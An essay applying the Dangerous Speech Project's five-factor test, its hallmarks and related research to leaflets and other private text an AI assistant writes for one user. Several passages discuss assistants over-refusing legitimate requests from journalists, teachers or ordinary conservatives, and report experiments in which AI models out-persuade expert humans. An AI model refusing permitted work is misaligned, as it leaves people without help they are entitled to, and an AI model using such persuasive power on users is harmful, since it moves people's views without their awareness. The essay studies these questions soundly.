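# Applying dangerous-speech analysis to what AI assistants write for a single user

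## The five-factor test and what an assistant can see

Dangerous speech is any expression, whether spoken, written or drawn, that can raise the risk of its audience committing or condoning violence against people from another group. Susan Benesch, an American scholar who came to the subject through genocide law, coined the term in the early 2010s and founded the Dangerous Speech Project in Washington. The project's *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide* (2018) explains how to recognize such speech by asking about five things: the message, the speaker, the audience, the social and historical context, and the medium.

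People have mostly used the method on public speech, such as radio broadcasts and social media posts. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude instead writes for one person in a private conversation, and it has to decide whether to write the text before anyone else can read it. Several of the five questions concern people the assistant cannot observe when it makes that decision.

### The definition, part by part

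The Project uses the word "risk" because people commit violence for many reasons and often cannot say what moved them. It does not claim to show that a given speech caused a given killing, except when others force someone to commit violence under a credible threat of death. Calling a message dangerous is an educated guess about its likely effect on other people.

Some critics think the guess is a poor one. FIRE, a US free-speech organization, summarizes research finding that radio mainly helped people who had already decided to act coordinate with others. It also reports that little research implies hate speech by ordinary people, as opposed to governments, is dangerous. This matters for assistants because nearly all of their users are ordinary people. The Project's guide describes a case that points the other way. Mobs in India killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018, while false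 rumours about child kidnappers spread from one WhatsApp user to the next. This doesn't prove that the rumours caused the killings, but it is decent evidence of a risk, and the definition concerns only risk.

The Project defines violence as direct bodily harm. This excludes discrimination, social exclusion, incitement to self-harm, and doxing, which is publishing someone's private details in order to endanger them. The Project doesn't consider these harms trivial, but it chose physical violence because people can more easily measure it and agree on what it is. A leaflet that urges a boycott of a minority's shops may therefore be objectionable, but it is dangerous speech only if it also makes an attack on the shopkeepers seem more acceptable.

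The definition covers condoning violence because, even in mass atrocities, only a small proportion of people (usually young men) do the killing. Many more, including the killers' siblings, friends and teachers, approve of or encourage them. A text can therefore be dangerous even if it leads no reader to commit violence.

Finally, the speech must target a group whose members share a characteristic that is meaningful to the audience. This is usually race or religion, but it can also be an occupation, such as journalism. Having attended the same school is not enough. Speech against one person normally doesn't count, unless the audience sees that person as representing a group. The Project gives the example of Malala Yousafzai, the Nobel laureate, whom some Pakistanis have attacked both as an individual and as a leader of supposedly traitorous women.

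### From incitement to early warning

Benesch began with the problem that courts had no good way to tell incitement to genocide from ordinary racist talk, even though international law already made "direct and public" incitement a crime. *Inciting Genocide, Pleading Free Speech* (2004) describes the cover of a Rwandan tabloid from November 1991, before the genocide of the Tutsi started in April 1994. The cover showed a machete beside a question about which weapons to use against the "inyenzi", or cockroaches, a word that had once referred to Tutsi rebels and became a slur for any Tutsi.

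*Vile Crime or Inalienable Right* (Benesch, 2008) discusses a case that shows the confusion. In November 1992 the politician Léon Mugesera told more than 1,000 Hutus that the "inyenzi" were about to exterminate them. In 2003 a Canadian appeals court read the speech and concluded that he was a "fervent supporter of democracy". Two years later Canada's Supreme Court found that the same speech was incitement to genocide.

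Benesch's remedy, which she also summarized for a law blog in Opinio Juris' *Vile Crime or Inalienable Right* (2008), was to ask whether, when the speaker spoke, there was a reasonable possibility that the speech would lead to genocide, whether or not one followed. Six questions were to settle it:

1. Did the audience understand the speech as a call to commit genocide?
2. Could the speaker influence the audience, and could the audience carry out a genocide?
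3. Had the targeted group suffered recent violence?
4. Could people still hear opposing views?
5. Did the speaker dehumanize the group, that is, describe its members as less than human, and justify killing them?
6. Had the audience already received similar messages?

A reader with nothing but a transcript could answer the fifth question and perhaps none of the others.

In *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide* (2009), Benesch proposed the framework for early warning as well as for courts, and early warning became its main use. She widened its scope from genocide to violence between groups in general and cut the questions to five. One earlier version, reproduced in the Open University's *Introduction to Understanding Hate Speech*, asked whether listeners understood the speech as a call to violence, in place of the current question about the message. The first guidelines appeared in 2013,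 and the Dangerous Speech Project replaced them with the *Practical Guide* in December 2018.

*Dangerous Speech* (Benesch, 2023) describes early-warning work in Kenya, where violence after the 2007 election killed more than 1,200 people and drove more than 600,000 from their homes. Before the next national election, in 2013, a project called Umati (Kiswahili for "crowd") employed full-time monitors to collect vitriolic speech in six languages. They scored the speaker's influence and the text's inflammatory force from 1 to 3 each, and sorted each example as offensive, moderately dangerous or very dangerous. Benesch concedes that the scoring was of limited use when nobody knew who the speaker was, which is often the case online.

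At one of the team's meetings, a monitor had marked the sentence "I hate Raila" as dangerous. Benesch, who devised the test, objected that it named a politician, Raila Odinga, not a group. The monitor explained that in Kenya at that time, saying you hated Raila meant saying you hated the Luo, the ethnic group he helped lead. Benesch had missed this because she lacked the monitor's local knowledge. The Project's guide accordingly tells analysts to know the language, culture and conditions of the place well, or to work with advisers who do. In his survey of the field, Gagliardone (2019) found that the framework appealed especially to local organizations mapping trends around critical events.

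### Why the Project opposes censorship

Someone who has just identified a dangerous message might be expected to want it removed. The Project does not. It holds that censorship neither can nor should be the way to prevent this violence, and it does not propose to make dangerous speech a crime. (Incitement to genocide, a much narrower category, already is one, and Benesch's article of 2008 wanted courts to prosecute it vigorously.)

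Its reasons are mostly practical. Much harmful content is ambiguous, and moderators on a large platform will make many mistakes. Software has trouble distinguishing a hateful post from one denouncing it. People silenced by a government or company may also turn to violence because they have no peaceful way to express a grievance. The guide describes what happened when a group tried to place anti-Muslim signs on public transport in several US cities. In Detroit, where the signs never ran, public attention focused on the group's lost right to speak. In New York, where they did run, members of the public responded to them and put up their own advertisements defending Muslims.

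The Dangerous Speech Project prefers to make audiences harder to persuade. In Kenya, a popular television courtroom comedy-drama devoted four episodes to dangerous speech. In focus groups run by University of Pennsylvania researchers, young Kenyans who had watched those episodes understood incitement better than those who had watched other episodes. That is encouraging, though people who understand incitement may still fail to resist it. The Project also lists convincing people not to write dangerous speech as one way to interfere with it.

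"Censorship" is too strong a word for an assistant's refusal, which deletes nobody's words and leaves the user free to write the leaflet unaided. But the worry about mistakes still applies. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless or legitimate request, can affect a journalist or a teacher as easily as an agitator.

### How it differs from hate speech

Hate speech vilifies people because of a group identity. Definitions vary, but none requires a risk of violence. The Project complains that the term is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the speaker must feel hatred, spread it, or make somebody feel hated. Sponholz (2023), in *Hate Speech*, thinks this sort of complaint is misplaced, because definitions from the United Nations, the Council of Europe, Facebook and Twitter all describe a symbolic attack on people based on an identity factor, and hatred as an emotion is not part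 of that core. Sponholz seems right about the core. But one can establish that a text attacks a group without asking what its readers will do next, which is what defines dangerous speech.

Hate speech is best known for hurting the people it describes when they hear it, while dangerous speech does much of its harm by leading other people to fear a group and then accept violence against it. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) treats dangerous speech as a kind of hate speech, but the Dangerous Speech Project holds that the two categories only partly overlap, because fear can lead people to accept violence without any hatred. A calm, courteous letter warning parents that the families across the river are collecting weapons contains no insult, but in a tense town it could be far more dangerous than a slur scrawled on a wall. An assistant that looked only for abuse would help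 polish the letter while refusing to write the slur.

### Five factors, two of them indispensable

The message is the content, including any hallmarks, which are rhetorical patterns that recur in dangerous speech. The speaker matters because of their influence over the audience, which may come from office, fame or being a trusted friend. The audience matters because fear, grievance or circumstance can make people ready to accept a message that justifies violence. The context is anything about the place and its history that has lowered the barriers to violence, such as earlier attacks or competition for land. The medium is how the message is delivered, and it adds to the danger when it reaches many people or the audience trusts it above other sources.

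The answers place a message on a spectrum from not dangerous through slightly dangerous to very dangerous. The same message can become more dangerous over time, because earlier messages prepare people for later ones. Benesch quotes a witness at the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda saying that the radio station RTLM had spread petrol through the country "little by little", so that one day it could set the whole country on fire.

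The five factors do not carry equal weight. An anonymous flyer, for example, can be dangerous even though it has no known speaker. According to the Project, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience must always be present. However strong one is, it cannot make up for the absence of the other. Even an extremely violent pamphlet poses little danger if its readers find it ridiculous.

### What a private exchange contains

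Suppose a man asks an assistant for a one-page leaflet about the families who have moved into the old barracks, adding that people need to see how serious this is. The assistant writes its reply from his messages and any file he attaches. It may also have instructions from the operator (the business that runs the product), which the user usually does not see. These might describe the product as a writing tool for a housing charity, or might not specify a purpose. The assistant may also have notes from the man's earlier conversations if the product has a memory feature, and a few pages about the barracks if it can search the web.

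After that, the assistant can't see what happens to the leaflet unless the man comes back and tells it. He may close the window and forget the leaflet, tone it down for the parish newsletter, or sharpen it and push 500 copies through letterboxes the night before a march. The text in the window is a private output, meaning text that an assistant writes in a conversation only one user can see. Anything the man does to put it before other people is later distribution.

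| Factor | What the assistant observes | What it can infer | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | The request and its own reply, word for word | Double meanings, if it knows the local code | How particular readers will take the words |
| Speaker | What the user says about himself | His likely role, from the task and tone | Who will put a name to the text, and how much influence that person has |
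| Audience | The user's side of the conversation; any readers he mentions | The user's state of mind; likely readers | Who will read it, and how susceptible they are |
| Context | Places and events in the prompt or in search results | Tensions it has learned about in training | The mood on the street this week |
| Medium | A private chat; the format the user wants | The likely channel (a leaflet suggests letterboxes) | Where the text goes, how far and how often |

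The message is the only one of the five factors that an assistant can see much of directly. Much of its information about the other four comes from the user, who may be mistaken or lying.

### The missing audience

The assistant sees all of the content but usually knows very little about the audience, and both elements are indispensable. A comparison in the Dangerous Speech Project's library applies here: judging posts by their content alone is like studying cigarettes but not lungs to find out what smoking does.

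The user is also an audience, and sometimes the only one who matters. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill British man whose chatbot companion allegedly indulged his fantasy of being an assassin. Jonathan Hall, a British official, had called it the only case he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have conversed about planning an attack. GNET responds that there is now a growing list of confirmed cases in which extremists have conversed with generative AI. When the user is the susceptible reader, as in Chail's case, the assistant has at least some evidence about him. The case of the man with the leaflet is harder, because the people whose susceptibility matters are his neighbours.

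Human analysts do not usually face this gap. The Umati monitors knew the public whose messages they were judging: Kenyans approaching an election that many feared, a few years after the last round of killing. Benesch defines dangerousness as the capacity of speech "as disseminated" to inspire violence, and a private output has been disseminated only to the user. Strictly, an assistant can only assess how dangerous the text would become if it were later distributed in one way or another.

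Under this test, a text is dangerous only if its content is inflammatory and its audience is susceptible to it. An assistant can therefore write text that isn't inflammatory without knowing anything about the readers. This covers nearly everything people ask for, though coded language can look innocent to an outsider. When the content is inflammatory, the assistant can't confirm from the text that the audience is susceptible, so it can conclude only that the text might be dangerous.

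A search found no published work by the Dangerous Speech Project on private assistant outputs, though its library is large and such a piece may exist. The library had an "AI" tag in early 2026, and the Project's staff have written about AI, chiefly as a possible tool for counterspeech, which means replying to hatred in order to undermine it. Mun and Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, studied what people who do this work need from AI. Benesch and Buerger (2024), in *Can AI Rescue Democracy?*, argued against handing online debate over to it. A team at the University of Notre Dame has worked on generating replies to toxic speech with language models, in what the Kroc Institute's *AI for Public Discourse* describes as a formal partnership with the Project. All of this work concerns the use of AI to answer hateful messages that are already public, whereas the man with the leaflet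 wants the assistant to write one.

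## Message: what the text alone can show

When the man asks for his leaflet about the families in the old barracks, the assistant knows almost nothing about his neighbours, but it controls every word of the draft and can check it for the five hallmarks. The Dangerous Speech Project says that all the dangerous speech it has found contains at least one of them. But the Project began by studying rhetoric that came before major violence, and the same patterns may be just as common where no violence followed, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Project also warns that a hallmark doesn't make a message dangerous, and it expects the list to grow.

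### The five hallmarks

Dehumanization means describing a group as other or less than human. The Khmer Rouge government, whose soldiers killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, called its enemies "microbes", and one of its slogans was "what is infected must be cut". People already know what to do about an infection, so the comparison implies the remedy. It also makes the victims' deaths seem unimportant, or even useful. Dehumanization can also make a group seem stronger than human, as when Japanese propaganda in the Second World War portrayed American and British leaders as demons.

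Accusation in a mirror means claiming that another group plans the violence that one's own side is being urged to commit. The name comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Butare, Rwanda, after the genocide. Ratko Mladić, the general who directed the killing of more than 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, had earlier claimed that Muslims, Germans and Croatians were planning "the complete annihilation of the Serbian people". Virtually every legal system accepts self-defence as an answer to a homicide charge, and this hallmark extends that excuse to a whole people. The Project considers the technique especially powerful because it makes violence seem necessary, whereas dehumanization only makes violence seem acceptable.

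A threat to group integrity or purity need not involve physical danger. In 1931 the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* printed a cartoon of an apple sliced open by a knife marked with a swastika. Inside was a worm with a caricatured Jewish face, and the caption blamed Jews for whatever was rotten. The cartoon implies that the readers' group is being spoiled from within and will recover only if they cut the contaminant out, but it shows no attack on anybody.

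The assertion of attack on women and girls appeals to a duty almost every society teaches men: to protect women and children, even if that means killing the attacker. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, white mobs destroyed the homes of Black residents after a report that Black men had assaulted white women. The women in such stories often stand for the purity of the whole group, so readers take an alleged assault on one woman as an assault on everyone in the group.

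Messages that question in-group loyalty attack members of the audience's own group, and some never mention the target group. In December 1990 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called Hutus traitors if they had romantic or business relationships with Tutsis. During the genocide, Hutu killers also murdered many moderate Hutus. Messages like this silence the people most likely to object and make it risky to stay out of the violence.

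None of the five is an order to attack. The psychologist Colleen Sinclair explains in the Mississippi Free Press that direct commands to commit violence are rare, even in propaganda that preceded violence. She adds other warning signs, such as euphemisms ("cleansing" for murder) and talk that makes fighting honourable and refusing shameful. An assistant that objected only to explicit calls for violence would miss most of what the Project worries about.

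### Does dehumanization lead to violence?

Dehumanization is the best-known hallmark and also the most disputed. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that cruel people often understand that their victims are human. Philosophy Talk's *Toppling the Dehumanization Thesis* summarizes his argument that a man who wants revenge, or to teach somebody a lesson, is treating his victim as a moral agent who deserves punishment. A cockroach can't be humiliated, and Bloom wrote that the sadism of treating people like vermin "lies precisely in the recognition that they are not". He also drew on the philosopher Kate Manne, whom Cognition and Culture's *How human are the dehumanised?* quotes as saying that somebody capable of reason and judgment could also "coerce, manipulate, humiliate, or shame you".

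The Project quotes Bloom in its guide and agrees that people can attack others while perceiving them as human. Some other critics go further and suspect that "dehumanization" is only a forceful way of expressing dislike. People who read animal slurs about a group tend to attribute faults to it that only humans have, such as arrogance and corruption. If these critics are right, the hallmark indicates only intense hostility.

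Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*. They pooled existing studies covering 128,022 people, ran new studies with 3,773 people across four violent conflicts, including those in Ukraine and India, and ran an experiment with 753 Americans. They found that dehumanization was distinct from dislike and that people often meant it literally. It was particularly strongly linked to support for violence, even after the researchers accounted for dislike, and the experiment indicated that it can increase that support.

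This is good evidence that dehumanization is more than dislike. But the researchers measured support for violence, which is closer to condoning it than to committing it, and much of their evidence concerns what people already believe about a group, so it doesn't show that reading one dehumanizing leaflet makes anybody violent. The evidence is also less favourable for subtler forms of dehumanization. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* states its result in its title.

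There is less historical evidence about words. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, analysed Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 and found that it increasingly denied Jews human mental experience in the years before the Holocaust. After the killing began, the propaganda credited them with more capacity to plan and act, perhaps because propagandists had started portraying them as demons. These findings fit the theory, but they come from a single case. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* discusses the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who suggests that dehumanizing talk sometimes comes after the violence, when killers need to justify what they have done.

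Threat may also matter more than dehumanization. Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman's *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) used a language model to label 2.86 million social media posts from the 2024 US election for six rhetorical patterns, then measured how well each pattern predicted the others. Two links, one between "us and them" talk and threat and the other between threat and calls for action, supplied 74% of the predictive gain available from all fifteen possible links. The pair of links running through dehumanization supplied 14%. The finding is limited because "action" included deportation as well as violence, and the calls for action usually appeared before the talk of threat. Still, an assistant that removed a leaflet's comparison of people to vermin but kept its warning of a coming attack would probably have removed the less important part.

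### Keeping the claim and leaving out the hallmark

A monitor receives a message that somebody has already written. An assistant composes it, and can often give the user his argument without the hallmark. Suppose a woman wants a short case for admitting fewer migrants, and supplies the facts. The assistant could write:

> The government should halve the number of work visas for three years. Rents have risen faster than wages, and the towns that took in the most newcomers have run out of school places. Asylum offices take eighteen months to decide a claim. They should decide faster, and people whose claims fail on appeal should have to leave.

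Many people would dislike this paragraph, but it contains no hallmark of dangerous speech. Another version could ask for the same cut in visas but describe the arrivals as an infestation and claim that they are waiting until they have the numbers to drive everyone else out. It could warn that the nation can't survive the mixture, mention unnamed girls followed home from school, and call the members of parliament who approved the visas traitors. This version still mentions rents and school places, but its argument no longer depends on them. A reader who believed the rest would think that halving the number of visas was far too mild.

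Some hallmarks are harder to remove because they are factual claims, such as "they are planning to attack us" or "they assaulted a girl", rather than word choices, such as calling people an infestation. If the man with the leaflet says that two men from the barracks attacked someone, the assistant can keep the allegation but limit the text to those two men, what the police have confirmed, and how witnesses can come forward. A true allegation isn't necessarily safe, because the Project holds that dangerous speech can be equally effective whether it is accurate or false. But an assistant that refused to mention a real crime would be no use to a local reporter.

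Making the tone politer does not solve the problem either, since the letter about the families across the river was courteous throughout. Researchers call warnings of that kind "fear speech". *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), a study of Indian WhatsApp groups, explains that strict hate speech laws led many users to avoid direct calls for violence and turn readers against a community more subtly. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) describes fear speech as often sounding reasoned or cautionary. According to *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026), fear speech often reaches more people than hate speech because it seems more civil and evades moderation.

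Anti-smoking campaigns also use fear, so a frightening message is not necessarily dangerous. Studies of health campaigns find that frightening messages work best when they also tell people clearly what to do. If the same is true in politics, the worrying messages are those that present a whole group as a threat and give the reader something to do about it. A user who asks the assistant to make a rant sound professional may therefore get back a more dangerous text, with every insult removed but the claim of a threat intact.

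### Using a hallmark and quoting one

A history teacher who asks how the Khmer Rouge justified its killings needs to see the word "microbes" in the answer. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* relies on the conventional distinction between using hateful words and mentioning them. Its examples of people with good reasons to mention them include judges setting out the facts of a case and legislators debating a ban. The book prints offensive words in full, on the grounds that nobody could otherwise write intelligibly about borderline cases. Other scholars replace some of the letters with hyphens, and the legal scholar Mari Matsuda defends this as a way to keep readers from becoming desensitized.

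It is useful to ask whether an assistant's text presents a hallmark of dangerous speech to its reader as a reason to believe something about the group. An essay that quotes the *Kangura* commandments and explains how they isolated moderate Hutus does not use them that way. This distinction already matters in practice because OpenAI has a published rule on quoting propaganda.

Depiction is harder to judge. A novelist may need a demagogue who says inflammatory things, but fiction can still do harm. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people when he bombed a government building in Oklahoma in 1995, drew part of his motivation and guidance from *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel whose characters carry out a similar attack. A sensible check is to imagine the passage posted on its own. A complete ten-minute speech would work just as well as propaganda without the novel around it, while a few lines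 broken up by a frightened listener and a heckler would be weak.

### Why word lists fail, and how well software does

The Project says that nobody can write a list of forbidden words, because the same words can be inflammatory or benign depending on who says them to whom. Speakers also use code words, which bind insiders together and let a leader deny what he meant. The meaning of a code word may be purely local. An innocent word can also imply an accusation. Shankaran and colleagues give the example of a claim that refugees are going to destroy the country "again", which presupposes that they have already done so.

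Verma, Grover and colleagues (2024) did build such a list for *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech*. They took phrases from the Project's guide and used software to find similar ones. Even after they removed irrelevant results by hand, the list included "charity", "yeast", "beef" and "esprit de corps". It would also have missed a post that called people "virus-ridden" and undeserving of goodness. The researchers used the list only to gather material for their definition.

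The researchers had collected about 420,000 Twitter posts, written between January 2020 and February 2023, that contained both a COVID-19 keyword and an anti-Asian one. A few of them, including some who were Asian, used the Project's guide to draft a definition of violence-provoking speech as speech that could lead to violence against members of the community. Such speech could mention violence outright or encourage it indirectly, for example by dehumanizing people, blaming all of them for what some had done, or presenting them as a mortal threat. The definition excluded attacks on governments. It also excluded news reports, personal accounts of abuse, and replies opposing it, because quoting violence-provoking speech is different from using it.

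Two Asian graduate students and the Anti-Defamation League, a US anti-hate organization, then checked the definition. After that, 120 people who identified as Asian applied it to 1,000 posts, with three people judging each post. Community members therefore did more to test and apply the category than to invent it. At least two of a post's three judges called it hateful in 954 cases, but violence-provoking in only 246.

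The researchers scored their classifiers with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly with the share of posts that should have been flagged that the software found. A perfect score is 1. The best classifier reached 0.89 for hateful speech but only 0.69 for violence-provoking speech. Mixtral, a general-purpose language model, did best on hateful speech after seeing sixteen examples, but scored only 0.62 on violence-provoking speech.

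Most of the difficulty was in telling violence-provoking posts from merely hateful ones, which did not differ measurably in sentiment or swearing. For example, the classifier flagged two posts that used the same slur, but the judges called only one of them violence-provoking. That post accused Asians of stealing jobs and spreading disease and said that they "need to pay". The other said that the country should have closed its borders sooner.

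Later work has produced better results on some narrower tasks. In *Fear and Loathing on the Frontline* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human judges on explicit dehumanization in 97% of sampled posts by Russian war bloggers. *Beyond Hate Speech*, by Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, compared Claude, GPT, Mistral and Qwen at detecting dehumanizing language and found that only Claude performed strongly. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. None beat a smaller, specially trained model overall, though GPT-4 did beat one specialized model at spotting appeals to fear.

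Researchers have also begun to split the question into smaller ones. In *xList-Hate* (2026), a language model answers ten questions about a text, including whether it dehumanizes anyone and whether it endorses violence, and a simple decision tree combines the answers. A person can then see which answer produced the verdict.

False alarms remain common. The model that Gerard and colleagues chose found 93% of the true examples in their test, but about three in ten of its positive labels were wrong. Almost half of the test set was true examples. They are much rarer in ordinary writing, so a larger share of the positive labels would be wrong there, and false alarms can lead an assistant to over-refuse. None of these newer studies repeats Verma and colleagues' comparison, so they don't show whether software has become better at separating violence-provoking speech from hatred.

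### Are the hallmarks politically neutral?

The Project says that all groups of humans use these techniques, but critics can point out that most of the recent Western examples in its guide come from the political right. For "flood" metaphors, the guide cites Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, on "illegal infiltrators from Africa", and a *Daily Mail* headline about a "tidal wave of migrants". It also cites Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán, both in office when the guide appeared, for calling migrants and refugees a "trojan horse". The guide acknowledges that its "flood" examples were meant to justify government policies of exclusion, which its own definition does not count as violence.

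Some researchers who borrow the framework broaden it further. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) names dangerous speech as the main theory behind one of its categories, but counts deportation and denial of entry as harms alongside killing. Gerard and colleagues illustrate calls for harmful action with the statement that "criminal illegal aliens" should be detained and deported, an ordinary position in many countries. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier, 2024) treats any text that evaluates a group negatively as dehumanizing. An assistant trained to avoid everything in these schemes would refuse to write many ordinary conservative arguments.

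The best reply starts with the Project's older examples, many of which come from the left. The Khmer Rouge were communists, and so was the Soviet official who told party organizers to "beat down the kulak agent", meaning landowning peasants who resisted collectivization. *Political narcissism predicts dehumanization of opponents among conservatives and liberals* (Dolan, 2024) reports on more recent research that found dehumanization in both groups. The reply also depends on keeping the Project's narrow definition of violence. Under that definition, a demand for deportations is not a hallmark, and "flood" is a reason to look at the audience and the context. An assistant asked for a speech about a flood of migrants can give the number instead, or keep the metaphor if nothing else in the text is inflammatory.

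An assistant can test its own consistency by changing the target. If it would object to calling migrants parasites, it should object to calling landlords or police officers parasites too. If it would write a harsh case against landlords, it should write an equally harsh case for closing the border.

This works well for dehumanization, but the critics have a stronger point about threats to group integrity. The sentence "Immigration on this scale will change our culture beyond recognition" comes close to that hallmark, but many people sincerely believe it and vote on it. It can't be reworded to remove the resemblance without changing the belief. The assistant should write the sentence, and treat it as a warning sign only when the text goes on to describe the newcomers themselves as a contaminant that readers must remove.

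## Speaker: the assistant, the user or the company

A leaflet about the families in the old barracks would do more harm if it came from the chair of the parish council than from someone nobody had heard of. This is why the Dangerous Speech Project treats influence as the core of the speaker factor. It defines dangerous speech by its effect on an audience, so whether the audience will listen matters more than whether the speaker is sincere or even wrote the words.

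Political office gives a speaker influence, and sometimes control over resources people need and the power to use force against those who disobey. But religious and cultural leaders often influence an audience more than politicians do, and a relative or close friend can too. The Project also counts companies and governments as speakers, and it holds that governments speak through their laws as well as their statements. One of its examples is a Russian law against distributing "homosexual propaganda" to minors, which it says endangers gay people by vilifying them. The source can also be unknown, as with an anonymous flyer.

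When an assistant writes the leaflet, the assistant, the user and the company that built the assistant could each be considered the speaker. The assistant addresses the user and may change his mind. The user addresses his neighbours if he puts the leaflet through their doors. The company helps shape everything the assistant writes.

### How persuasive is an assistant?

For the assistant, influence means the ability to change the mind of one person, the user reading its replies. It can see whether the user agrees or objects, but not how much the user trusts it. It holds no office and has no standing in the user's town, so it lacks most of the sources of influence in the Project's guide, but it can still be very persuasive.

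The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The AIs included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

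| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
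| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
| AI | An instruction to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the main analysis of the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

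The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very bad at noticing a partner's false claims.

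This influence is unusual by the guide's standards because participants didn't know what they were talking to, so the AI could not rely on a reputation. It persuaded them through what it wrote and how much it wrote, which in the five-factor test belong as much to the message as to the speaker. The AI's advantage is probably smaller in a one-page leaflet, which has limited space and can't answer a reader's objections. But even the AI that wrote short, slow messages was as persuasive as a coached debater, and most people who write leaflets are less persuasive than that.

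The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

None of this shows that an assistant could talk somebody into violence. Giving away part of a small bonus costs little and most people approve of it, whereas attacking a neighbour can mean prison and goes against what nearly everyone is taught from childhood. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on behaviour. Agreeing with a policy is closer to condoning violence than to committing it, but the experiments did not measure willingness to accept harm to a group.

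The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring when a user could act soon after the conversation, such as at a march the next day. The researchers also did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, so the results don't show what happens to somebody who talks to an assistant every day.

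The participants were paid volunteers and may differ from a user who is already frightened of the people he asks about. Dangerous speech mostly works on people who already lean towards its message. In the experiments, the AI's lead over humans was smaller among people who already leaned towards the position (3.7 points) than among those who leaned against it (8.7 points), perhaps because the first group had less room to move. The experiments give good reason not to dismiss a private reply as harmless just because it has only one reader, but they are poor evidence of how much a reply would add to the risk of violence.

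### The user as speaker

Once the leaflet goes out, the influence that matters is the user's. His neighbours will see his name or recognize him at the door, and they may never learn that software wrote the text. The assistant has only what he has said about his standing in the town, so it can't tell whether his neighbours dismiss him as a crank or trust him because he coached their children at football.

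That standing may matter more than good drafting. The persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg's team cautions that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. Benesch and Buerger argued that when someone is attacked online, a supportive message from an AI can't give them the same sense of solidarity as one from another human, however warm the wording. The source seems likely to matter for hostile messages too. Readers of a neighbour's warning about the barracks learn what he claims to be afraid of, and also that people like them are afraid. A user whom readers trust can put his own name to fluent text written by a capable assistant.

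When a user claims to hold high office, the assistant should be more willing to help write a public statement, but should also take more care to keep the hallmarks of dangerous speech out of it. A user who says she is the mayor has a plausible reason to want a statement about the barracks. If she is telling the truth, though, an inflammatory statement from her would be more dangerous than the same words from almost anyone else in town.

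### The second speaker

The user may also change the text before anyone else reads it. The Project calls someone a "second speaker" if they make a message dangerous by passing on or distorting what another person made. Its main example is a video that spread on WhatsApp in India in mid-2017 and seemed to be security-camera footage of a child being kidnapped. A Pakistani charity had staged the kidnapping for a film to raise awareness of child abduction, and the film ends with the child's safe return. Somebody cut the ending, the charity's name and any mention of the campaign, and the new version accused people in India of kidnapping children.

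Most people who shared the clip did not know about the charity's original film. The clip was among the kidnapping rumours that circulated during India's mob killings, and the Dangerous Speech Project writes that it inspired lynchings. That link is hard to prove, but the cut version was plainly far more dangerous than the original, which was not inflammatory.

An assistant can end up in the charity's position. A user might ask for a sample of the kind of leaflet that turns a town against newcomers, with a note under each paragraph explaining how it manipulates the reader. The notes make the leaflet a lesson in resisting propaganda, but the user can delete them and print the leaflet as propaganda.

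The added risk, meaning the risk that exists because the assistant wrote the text, depends partly on how much work the second speaker would have to do. Whoever distorted the charity's film had to cut the footage and invent an accusation, which the charity could hardly have planned for. The user with the annotated leaflet only has to delete the annotations. Nearly all of the dangerous content would have come from the assistant, so the added risk would be much higher.

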